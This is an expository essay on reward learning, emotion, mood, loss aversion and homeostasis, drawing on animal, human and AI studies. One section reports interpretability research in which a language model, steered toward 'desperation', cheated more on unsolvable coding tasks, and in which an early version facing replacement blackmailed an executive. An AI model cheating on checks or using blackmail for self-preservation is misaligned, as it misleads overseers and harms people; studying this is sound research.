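A robot on a path towards a cliff loses 10 points if it falls. If it estimates punishment by assuming that it will always act well, every square has a value of 0, even at the edge, because it would never step off. MaxPain's punishment learner instead assumes that the robot will always act badly. With γ = 0.9, the square at the edge has a value of −10, the next square back −9 and the one behind that −8.1. The robot therefore gets a warning well before it reaches the cliff, which is useful if it is still learning and likely to make mistakes. In Elfwing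 and Seymour's simulations, adding the second learner made early exploration much safer.

In the original algorithm, the two learners only influence each other when the robot chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version in which each also affects what the other learns. The reward learner's policy is

π⁺(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) × exp[ηQ⁺(s,a)]

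where p is the probability that the pain-avoiding policy would choose action a, Q⁺ is the expected future reward, and η sets how much reward counts. Suppose the pain-avoiding policy chooses a narrow short cut 10 per cent of the time and a wide corridor 90 per cent of the time, and let η = 1. If the short cut is worth 1 more in reward, the robot should take it about 23 per cent of the time. If it is worth 3 more, the figure rises to 69 per cent.

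Wang and Uchibe tested this with a simulated wheeled robot that had a camera and a laser scanner. The robot got 5 points for reaching a target and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared four learners in three mazes, with five runs each.

| Learner | What happened |
|---|---|
| One reward, ordinary deep learning | Longest routes and most collisions |
| One reward, with less extreme value estimates | Far fewer collisions, but still long routes |
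| Separate reward and punishment learners | Collisions fell quickly and routes were short, but safety varied in the hardest maze |
| Separate learners that influence each other | Slightly slower at first, then short routes and more consistent safety |

The separate learners clearly helped, but even without a separate punishment system, the second robot was much safer than the first. Wang and Uchibe tuned the settings for their new method in this study but took those for the older methods from earlier work, which may have favoured the new method. None of the methods guarantees safety, because the robot learns about collisions by having them.

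MaxPain makes up for a limitation of the learner, as the novelty reward did for Singh and colleagues' simulated bird. A robot that never made mistakes could walk safely along the cliff, and giving weight to the worst possible outcome would only slow it down.

### Do losses count double?

Many economists and psychologists think that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. They measure this loss aversion by a number λ, the weight people give a loss relative to an equal gain. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win 150 dollars or lose 100. The gamble is worth 75 − 50 = 25 dollars to them if λ is 1, but 75 − 2 × 50 = −25 dollars if λ is 2, in which case they should refuse it.

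Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018), published in a journal in 2024, reported a λ of only 1.31. A person with the first value should refuse the coin toss, while a person with the second should accept it.

People also differ widely in how averse they are to losses. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues offered real gambles to 3,000 people chosen to represent the US population. About half were willing to take gambles that would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss averse. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain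 why studies of students find so much of it.

The marketing researcher David Gal, quoted by Collins in *The case against loss aversion*, denies that people have any general bias towards avoiding losses over pursuing gains. He and his colleague Derek Rucker argue that the relative impact of gains and losses depends on the context. The method of measurement may matter too. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) examined other attitudes to risk in 166 papers and found that the method was the best predictor of the results. It is also unclear whether loss aversion depends on how people learn the odds. In the limited data available, *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?* (Busch and Pachur, 2024) found no credible difference between people who had read the odds and people who had learned them by sampling outcomes.

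These studies suggest that many people give losses extra weight, but that this isn't a fixed or universal feature of the human mind. People can also weaken the effect by thinking about a loss differently.

Loss aversion is compatible with maximising a single number, since a loss of 100 can count as −200. But that number depends on what a person regards as a loss. Someone with a λ of 2 refuses the coin toss above. If the choice is instead between a sure 100 dollars and a coin toss for 250 or nothing, the toss is worth 125, so the same person should accept it. The second choice is the first with 100 dollars added to every outcome. For a loss-averse person, adding a constant can therefore change the best choice even when nothing ends the task.

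### What a reward maximiser would lack

A capable learner could learn to avoid a great deal from negative reward alone. Solomon's dogs needed only to experience a bad outcome, predict it, and find that things went better than expected. But the learner has to survive its mistakes, so it also needs innate defences or a warning signal that comes before fatal harm.

Pain is such a signal, and it needs its own sensors and nerves. An animal could then count it as a negative reward, add it to its other rewards, and learn from the total. The Parkinson's experiments don't rule this out, because one dopamine signal could train both pathways involved. MaxPain gives a better reason to keep reward and punishment apart, since a learner can't use one forecast to estimate both the best and the worst that might follow.

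Pain changes what an agent maximises only by adding a negative term to the sum of its rewards. A robot that loses points for collisions, for example, will give up some speed to avoid them. So a critic who lists punishment as separate from reward has to mean more than pain. The innate tendency to freeze is a better candidate for a separate system, because it adds nothing to the sum and can stop an animal from getting the highest total it could.

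## Emotion and its regulation

Critics who say that reward isn't enough often mention emotion regulation. Whether a mind needs emotion is a separate question from whether it needs to regulate emotion, because regulation requires emotions but an agent could have emotions without being able to regulate them.

### What emotion could do for a reward seeker

Emotion might simply be a signal of value. In *Emotion and decision-making explained*, Rolls (2015) defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce. For Rolls, these states occur between recognising what is at stake and acting on it. An animal can freeze at a sound without any such state, because the sound can trigger the freezing directly. But someone who smells smoke has to work out what to do, and her fear lasts while she works it out.

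Sutton's idea that a rise in expected reward feels good doesn't distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. Rolls's wider theory partly does, because it classifies emotions by what happens to the reward or punisher.

| | It comes, or seems about to | It stops, or fails to come |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pleasure, elation | Frustration, anger, sadness |
| Punisher | Fear | Relief |

Losing a reward tends to cause anger if the person can still do something about it and sadness if she can't. The emotion also depends on the particular reward or punisher, so a growling dog and a friend's contempt cause different feelings.

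The AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made a similar comparison in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He called emotions "some kind of a value function thing". A value function is a learned estimate of value, and Sutskever suggested that evolution built emotions into ours. But he also said that an AI system can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. If so, emotion speeds up learning but adds no new ability, although an animal that learns too slowly may die before it has learned enough.

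Doya (1999), in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, suggests a different role for emotion, which is to adjust the settings that every reward learner has, such as how fast it learns. Engineers usually choose these settings by trial and error. Doya proposed that in animals, four chemicals adjust them, and that a few small groups of neurons release these chemicals across much of the brain. He developed the proposal in a 2002 article.

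| Chemical | What it represents or sets |
|---|---|
| Dopamine | The prediction error, δ |
| Serotonin | How much later rewards count, γ |
| Noradrenaline | How strongly the animal favours the better action, β |
| Acetylcholine | How fast it learns, α |

The setting β appears in a common rule for choosing between actions:

P(a) = exp[βQ(a)] / the sum of exp[βQ] over all the actions

where Q is an action's estimated value. If one action is worth 2 and another 1, the agent chooses the better one 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 5. A low β suits an animal in a new place, which needs to explore, and a high β suits one that knows its surroundings. Doya suggested that we think of emotion as the system that adjusts these settings, and that many emotional disorders occur when learning runs out of control.

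The evidence supports parts of this scheme, but matching one chemical to each setting is probably too simple. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from an online textbook, describes experiments in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and in which stimulating these neurons made animals more willing to wait. But other experiments link the same neurons to changing one's mind and to the speed of learning. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, a meta-analysis, found that serotonin promoted learning from punishment, and that both serotonin and dopamine made people value rewards more relative to the time or effort they required.

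### Mood as a running average

Moods last longer than emotions and often aren't about anything in particular. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that mood tracks whether things in general have been getting better or worse. For example, rain may make every fruit tree in a valley more productive, and an animal that updates its estimate for each tree separately will adjust slowly. If several trees in a row are better than expected, it makes sense to expect more from the next one too.

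In their model, mood m is a running average of recent prediction errors, and it colours how good each new reward seems:

m ← m + η[(r − v) − m]

v ← v + η(r + fm − v)

Here r is the reward, v is the value the animal expected, η sets the speed of learning, and f sets how much mood affects perception. Suppose an animal expects 5 fruits from each tree and every tree now has 10. Let η = 0.5 and f = 1.

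| Tree | Mood on arrival | New estimate, ignoring mood | New estimate, with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Third | 3.75 | 7.5 | 9.4 |

Eldar and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this effect in people. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost 7 dollars on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid about as well as the first. Participants with unstable moods later preferred the second set if they had won on the wheel and the first set if they had lost.

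### An equation for happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, measured how rewards affect happiness from minute to minute. Twenty-six people made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were. This equation fitted their answers best:

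Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁Σγ^(t−j)CR(j) + w₂Σγ^(t−j)EV(j) + w₃Σγ^(t−j)RPE(j)

CR is a sure reward the person took, EV is the average value of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error when they saw the result. The sums run over all the choices so far. The forgetting factor, γ, averaged 0.61, so an event five choices ago had only 8 per cent of the effect of one that had just happened.

Suppose someone's happiness is normally 50 out of 100, and that each pound of expected value adds 4 points and each pound of prediction error adds 7. If we ignore earlier choices, the equation gives these results:

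| Gamble | Result | Expected value | Prediction error | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £2 | £1 | +£1 | 61 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £0 | £1 | −£1 | 47 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | £0 | −£1 | +£1 | 53 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£2 | −£1 | −£1 | 39 |

Getting nothing makes people less happy if they could have won and happier if they could have lost. Participants gained about £8.50 on average but were no happier at the end than at the start. The equation also fitted the answers of 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for no money. A preregistered replication mostly confirmed the results, according to the entry *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* in FORRT's database of replications.

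Later studies have complicated the equation. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a prize did not indicate which option was more likely to win. People's happiness varied with their surprise at which option won, but not with the size of the prize. Keren, Zheng and colleagues, in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, found that early events affect mood more strongly than recent ones, which contradicts the equation's forgetting term.

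These results make it unlikely that momentary happiness is the reward people maximise. If it were, participants would have had little reason to care about the money they gained. Happiness looks more like a by-product of learning, or a signal of how the learning is going.

### Elliot and the card decks

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had been a good husband and a capable employee. When Elliot was in his thirties, surgeons removed a tumour and some damaged tissue from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards he scored well on intelligence tests, and could think of solutions to social problems and foresee their consequences. But he might spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, then lost his savings in a bad business venture, and went through two divorces. He told Damasio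 this without distress, and said that things that once moved him no longer did.

Damasio concluded that people need emotion to choose well. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the body reacts to an option before the person has thought it through, and this reaction steers them away from bad options. His colleague Antoine Bechara and others tested this in 1994 with a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, each from one of four decks.

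| Decks | Win per card | Losses per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players at first preferred A and B but gradually moved to C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing A and B. In a 1997 study, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never showed this anticipatory sweating, and some went on choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

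In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy players and asked them much more detailed questions. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and their answers often showed better judgment than their choices. Bodily reactions might still help people choose, but the task no longer showed that the body responds to the difference between the decks before people are aware of it.

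Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients' mistakes could come from their difficulty in unlearning an early preference. Players prefer decks A and B at first because the heavy losses in those decks come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with such damage played as well as healthy people.

A simple reward learner could solve the Iowa gambling task by averaging the payoffs from each deck, since decks A and B lose 25 dollars a card on average and decks C and D gain 25. The task therefore shows that good choices need up-to-date estimates of value, but not that those estimates have to involve feeling.

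Elliot's life is harder to explain this way, because he did badly at so many things for so long. Sutskever told Patel about a similar patient, who felt no emotion and took hours to choose his socks. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, objects that the damage may have harmed the man's thinking as well as his emotions. The same objection applies to Elliot, since an injury can affect both.

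Elliot was also an adult when he was injured, so he could still draw on what he had learned with a healthy brain. In 1999 Steven Anderson and others, including Damasio, described two young adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Their general intelligence was normal, but unlike Elliot they also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. Perhaps people need these brain areas to acquire social knowledge as well as to use it, though two cases are limited evidence.

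Gros (2021), in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, argues that any human-level AI would need emotions. Reasoning can show how to reach a goal, but an agent can't calculate which goals to pursue over a lifetime, because the future is too hard to predict. Gros proposes that emotions let us compare very different activities. In his design, an agent that plays several games rates each one afterwards as satisfying, challenging or boring. Its "character" is the mixture of these experiences it prefers, and it adjusts how often it plays each game to match that mixture.

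Suppose the agent wants half its games to be satisfying and half challenging. If chess satisfies it 80 per cent of the time and challenges it otherwise, and Go satisfies it 30 per cent of the time, it should play chess in two games out of five. If each game had a fixed reward, this mixture could never earn more on average than always playing the game with the higher reward. But the design shows only that emotion-like ratings can be used to choose between goals. An ordinary reward for novelty could also keep an agent from playing only chess.

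### Ways to change a feeling

The psychologist James Gross sorts ways of regulating emotion by when they act. Suppose a man is nervous about giving a wedding speech.

| What he changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Which situation he is in | He declines to speak |
| The situation itself | He asks a friend to speak with him |
| What he attends to | He looks at a friendly face |
| What the situation means to him | He reminds himself that the guests want him to do well |
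| How he responds | He hides his shaking hands |

The first two are ordinary actions, and any agent that can foresee fear could learn them. The others happen mostly within the person. In an experiment published in 1998, Gross showed people a film of an amputation. Those who tried to view it with detachment, as a doctor might, felt less disgust. Those who tried to hide their reactions looked calmer but felt just as disgusted, and their bodies showed more signs of stress.

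These methods have modest effects. In 2012 Thomas Webb, Eleanor Miles and Paschal Sheeran combined 306 comparisons and found that changing the meaning of a situation shifted emotion by about a third of a standard deviation. Changing the response had about half that effect, and directing attention had none on average.

Quentin Huys and Daniel Renz (2017) described emotion and its regulation in terms of planning. Nobody can work out every consequence of every option, so people have to choose what to think about. Huys and Renz proposed that emotions narrow the options and outcomes a person considers. For example, someone facing a bear thinks about escape rather than dinner. On this account, regulating emotion means choosing how to evaluate one's situation, and a person can make that choice through innate reactions, habit, rules of thumb or deliberate planning.

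A woman who is afraid of a job interview might think only about the unpleasant hour ahead. If that hour is worth −3 to her and staying at home is worth 0, she prefers to stay at home. If she calms down enough to consider the job, which she values at 20 and thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of getting, the interview is worth 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3, and she should go. Her goal is the same, but she now takes more of the consequences into account.

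In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues showed that regulation can change choices about money. People chose between gambles and sure amounts, sometimes treating each choice as the only one and sometimes thinking like a trader with many investments. Thinking like a trader reduced both their loss aversion and how much they sweated in response to losses compared with gains. Someone who counts losses double should refuse a coin toss to win 150 dollars or lose 100. If regulation lowers the weight on losses to 1.4, they should accept it, because the toss is then worth 75 − 1.4 × 50 = 5.

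Emotion regulation may fail under stress, just when people need it. Candace Raio and colleagues (2013) taught people to fear pictures of snakes or spiders by pairing some of them with mild shocks, then taught them to think about the pictures in less frightening ways. The next day, before seeing the pictures again, some participants held a hand in icy water to induce stress, while others used warm water. The warm-water group was less afraid than before, but the training no longer helped the stressed group. Planning is demanding, and stress seems to leave people with their simpler reactions.

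### Waiting for the second marshmallow

Self-control often means choosing a larger reward later over a smaller one now. In the studies Walter Mischel began in the 1960s, a young child could eat one treat immediately or wait alone for two. Children waited much longer if they couldn't see the treats, or if an adult had suggested they imagine marshmallows as clouds. Thinking about how marshmallows taste made waiting harder. So children could wait longer for the same reward by directing their attention and thinking about the marshmallows differently.

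In 1990 Mischel and his colleagues reported that, in some versions of the test, children who had waited longer later did better in school and coped better with stress. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) re-examined this in a larger and more varied group, concentrating on children whose mothers had no college degree. The link they found between waiting and achievement at age 15 was about half as strong as in the original work, and it shrank by two thirds when they accounted for family background, early ability and home environment. Jessica Sperber and colleagues (2024) followed about 700 of the children to age 26 and found that the test didn't reliably predict how they were doing as adults.

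A child who eats the marshmallow may also be making a sensible choice. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2013) had an adult promise children better art materials and then either bring them or come back with an excuse. In the marshmallow test that followed, children who had seen the adult keep the promise waited about 12 minutes on average, and the others about 3. A reward maximiser should wait only if it expects the second marshmallow to come, so the test measures trust as well as self-control. The replications suggest that whatever it measures at age four has little effect on a person's later life.

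### Why not just feel better?

If people can change how they evaluate things, they could seemingly make themselves happy without improving anything. The woman who fears her interview could decide the job isn't worth having. She would stop being afraid and stay at home content, but she would lose a prospect worth 3. To regulate her emotions well, she has to judge her way of thinking by its results, using a standard that her thinking can't change.

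Biology partly supplies such a standard. As Byrnes argues, the brain circuits that compute the main reward seem to learn very little, so a person can't stop feeling thirsty just by thinking. *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* offers an evolutionary reason. In its model, good and bad feelings arise from prediction errors and roughly track changes in an animal's prospects of surviving and reproducing. An ancestor who could feel full at will would have had fewer descendants.

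Inflated evaluations also tend to correct themselves. If the animal in the mood example stays at the third tree, its good mood raises its estimate above 12, although the tree never gives more than 10. The animal is then disappointed, and within four more visits its mood is bad. Eldar and colleagues suggest that mood swings like these could contribute to bipolar disorder.

Discounting bad news has a similar effect. Suppose a gamble pays 1 or −1 with equal chances, and someone adjusts her estimate of the average payoff by 30 per cent of the error after a win but only 10 per cent after a loss. Her estimate settles around 0.5, where the two adjustments balance, although the true average is 0. She is therefore disappointed by 0.5 on average. Eldar and colleagues think such optimism may help to explain persistent low mood.

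Pessimism isn't a reliable way to feel better either. In the happiness example, expecting £1 less from a gamble lowers a person's happiness by 4 points while she waits and raises it by only 3 once she knows the result. Rutledge and colleagues describe a possible exception. An airline could announce an even chance of a six-hour delay and then tell passengers that they will wait only one hour. According to the equation, this should leave the average passenger happier than no delay at all, though they point out that it could also have bad consequences for the airline.

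None of this fully prevents the problem. People drink to feel better, put off opening bills, and persuade themselves that a lump is harmless. These strategies work for a while because the consequences come late. An agent that discounts the future steeply has little reason to give them up, even if it understands what it is doing.

### Emotion in AI systems

*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to give AI systems internal states modelled on emotion. In one, a network that gave each memory an emotional label scored 51.1 per cent at recognising emotions in a set of film clips, against 46.1 per cent for a network without labels. In another, a language model playing a character matched the character's full personality type in 50 per cent of cases when it searched its memories by emotion as well as by meaning, up from 37.5 per cent. Neither result shows that emotion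 helps with other kinds of problem. The paper also describes a robot that apologised and showed feelings while helping people with a task. People found it more personable, but the work took much longer.

In *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification*, Landi, Rodrigues and Chinnici (2026) tested a system on recognising objects in small photographs, a task that has nothing to do with emotion. They trained one network to predict people's emotional reactions to pictures. A second network classified the photographs in the ordinary way, and a third also used the first network's output. The system blended the answers of the second and third networks, with weights that depended on the predicted emotion. It was more accurate than an ordinary network. But it also had more networks and more training data, and blending two classifiers often improves accuracy by itself, so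 the gain may not come from emotion. The system also doesn't regulate anything in Gross's sense, because it has no state that it acts to change.

An emotional signal can be useful even if the agent doesn't use it. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) designed one to help people who teach robots, because teachers often think a robot that keeps failing isn't learning. The signal is the average size of the robot's last five prediction errors, whether outcomes were better or worse than predicted. If a simulated cleaning robot unexpectedly breaks a vase, with a penalty of 1, and its other four errors were zero, the signal is 0.2. The signal rose when the robot was learning and faded as it mastered the task. It was meant to inform the teacher and didn't improve the robot's learning.

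Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, built a separate module that gives a language model a lasting personality and changing moods, and compared it with describing a personality in the model's instructions. The two versions handled social situations about equally well and chose the same basic action in 62 of 64 matched cases. The module made replies much shorter but used far more computation. Here, too, mood affected how the system expressed itself more than what it decided.

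### Desperation in a language model

Language models may already have something like emotions that nobody designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the patterns of internal activity that went with each emotion. They could then add a pattern to the model's activity, a technique called steering, and see what changed.

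Steering changed the model's stated preferences among 64 activities, which the researchers ranked with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Adding the pattern for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. If two activities had equal scores beforehand, the model would then choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time. Adding the pattern for "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points.

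The effects on behaviour were more worrying. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure and peaked when the model considered cheating. Strengthening this pattern made cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less common. In another test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced, and it blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate too. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but with strong anger the model told the whole company the executive's secret and so lost its leverage.

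When the researchers added desperation, the model sometimes cheated in calm, methodical prose. Gross found a similar mismatch between outward signs and inner state in people who hid their disgust. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to conceal the underlying state.

Other 2026 studies used the same technique. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine small models, but the test measured the emotion patterns, not how well the models performed. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, while steering towards anger reduced it to garbled swearing. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some emotions improved both ability and safety,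 but that a stronger emotion wasn't always better.

None of these experiments shows that the models feel anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly. They also found no lasting emotional state in Claude. The patterns followed whichever emotion mattered for the next words, including the emotions of characters in a story, although the model could keep track of emotions by looking back over the conversation. The patterns were therefore less lasting than the moods that Eldar and colleagues describe.

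### Would reward produce them?

A capable learner would acquire some of what emotion does from reward alone. Anything that learns values has a signal of how well things are going, and Li and colleagues describe robots that became cautious as their batteries ran down, without being programmed to. According to OIST, researchers have tuned even the settings in Doya's theory, both by reinforcement learning and by simulated evolution. In Claude, however, the emotion patterns came mostly from learning to predict human writing rather than from reward, and later training changed when they became active.

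Human emotions also depend on innate wiring, such as the neurons that release serotonin across the brain. An emotion that only estimates value doesn't change what a person maximises, but an emotion can change it by altering settings such as how much she discounts future rewards. If anger makes her care less about next week, revenge may become the best choice at that discount rate, and she may regret it once the anger passes.

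Regulation is less likely to need its own training signal. A child who finds that thinking about clouds helps her wait for a second marshmallow has learned from an ordinary reward, even though the action she learned was a thought. But she does need to notice what she is feeling. Gros argues that this is why we have conscious feelings, because an animal unaware of its hunger couldn't decide to hold back from food.

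It is harder to tell whether regulation changes what someone maximises. The woman with the interview wanted the same things throughout and just considered more of them. But when Sokol-Hessner's participants thought like traders, they accepted gambles they would otherwise have refused. Their choices would look the same whether regulation helped them get more reward or changed the reward itself. It helped them get more reward if their dislike of losses was a mistake about what would happen to them, and it changed the reward if losses really were that painful.

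## Whether people and animals maximise a single reward

An animal doesn't receive a score the way a program playing a video game does, so its brain has to produce its own reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this "the reward paradox". The world provides sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and the brain has to work out how good they are. Anyone who claims that people or animals maximise a single reward therefore has to explain how the brain does this. The most developed explanation starts with the needs of the body.

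### What water is worth

Animals survive by homeostasis, which means keeping bodily quantities such as water, salt and temperature near the levels needed for life. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as progress towards those levels. If hᵢ is the current level of one quantity and h*ᵢ is its ideal level, or set point, the animal's overall drive is

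D = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

and the reward for eating or drinking something is

r = D(before) − D(after)

The numbers n and m determine how much large needs outweigh small ones. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the same measure of overall need that Dulberg and colleagues used for their single-reward animal. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and each drink supplies 1 unit. The last column shows what the same drinks are worth if the animal is also 3 units short of food.

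| Drink | Water shortage before and after | Reward if only thirsty | Reward if also hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 → 3 | 7 | 5.63 |
| 2nd | 3 → 2 | 5 | 2.88 |
| 3rd | 2 → 1 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 4th | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 5th | 0 → 1 too much | −1 | −0.06 |

Water is very rewarding at first, but once the animal has had enough, another drink is mildly punishing. Hunger makes each of the first four drinks less rewarding, because water does not meet the animal's need for food.

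Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can, provided it discounts the future. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small, especially those that come soonest. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the first drive minus the last, so an animal that nearly died of thirst before reaching water would do as well as one that drank immediately.

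The theory also explains how animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals got a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they must have learned to warm themselves in advance. In the simulation, this response earns more reward because it prevents a larger departure from the set point later.

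Keramati and Gutkin point out that psychologists have often argued in a circle, saying that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. Their definition avoids this, because a researcher can measure an animal's temperature or water balance without watching what it chooses. It also leads to predictions that experiments could prove wrong, such as that a large enough portion of food should be less rewarding than a smaller one because it takes the animal past its set point.

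But need alone doesn't explain everything that animals eat and drink. Thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water put straight into the stomach, and animals will drink saccharin, which contains no energy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how much a food or drink will reduce a need. For very tasty foods, they add a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 2, the fifth drink in the table would be worth 1 instead of −1, so the animal would take it. This fits overeating, but a theorist could fit almost any amount of eating by choosing the size of the bonus.

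The brain also receives signals about food and drink after the taste has gone. In 2022 James Grove and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in mice respond to the body's hydration tens of minutes after a drink, while others respond to nutrients in the gut. Mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced dopamine neurons after the mice had drunk. Hormones such as ghrelin, which signals hunger, and leptin, which reflects body fat, also act on dopamine neurons. Lilian Weber and colleagues (2025) argue that the signal that really sustains the reward of food comes from digestion and goes unnoticed. These later signals could correct the brain's estimates from taste. The findings support the idea that reward is based on the body's needs, but they don't show that the brain adds all those needs into one number.

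### Set points for a career

Silver and colleagues treat the body as part of the agent's environment, but Juechems and Summerfield think this works less well for states of mind. A hamburger has less value for someone who is nervous about an exam, and less still for a committed vegetarian. It seems odd to treat nerves or moral convictions as part of the environment.

They propose that people learn set points for things like professional status, financial security and moral worth, and act to get closer to them. A schoolgirl who wants to be a lawyer picks that goal first, without comparing every possible future to find the most rewarding one. The goal gives her a reason to study tonight instead of seeing her friends, and her reward is then progress towards it.

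Juechems tested part of this idea by having people fill a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal. People's choices reflected both how many animals were on offer and which kind they had fewer of. One region of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the front of the brain, tracked the imbalance, and another tracked how far each choice reduced it. But because balance earned more money, someone who cared only about money would also have balanced the zoo.

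Evidence from ordinary life is mixed. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when fares were plentiful. In 2015 the economist Henry Farber examined records of all the city's taxi trips over five years and found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more.

The theory also doesn't fully explain where goals come from. Set points for water and temperature are probably innate, but the goal of becoming a lawyer is not. If people choose goals because they expect them to be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals serve more basic ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people set goals.

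### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

A simple reward learner stores a value for each cue and changes it only through experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats are limited in this way. Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, some pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

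After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies act as if they badly lacked salt. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day, when the salt lever appeared without any salt water, they approached it at once and sniffed and nibbled it. They ignored the third lever as before, and their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase. They tasted the salt water again only later, and although they now liked it, tasting it didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. Once their salt levels had recovered, they largely lost interest in the lever.

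A stored value can't explain this. Every experience with the lever had been bad, so its value was negative, and the rats needed at least one good taste of salt to start correcting it. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds a term for the animal's present state to what it has learned. Leaving out later events, the formula is

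pull of the cue = r + log κ

where r is the learned value and κ reflects the animal's state. In the normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so a lever with a learned value of −3 repels the rat. If log κ rises to 5, the same lever has a pull of +2. Multiplying the learned value by a positive number couldn't have made the lever attractive, since the result would still be negative. And because the sugar lever's pull didn't change, the effect of the state must depend on what each lever predicts.

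The homeostatic theory can also explain the result, as long as the rat remembers that the lever means salt and recalculates the reward. By the formula in the water example, 2 units of salt give a reward of −4 to a rat that already has enough and +12 to one that is 4 units short. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that rats don't rely only on stored values, but they could still be maximising a reward that depends on their current needs.

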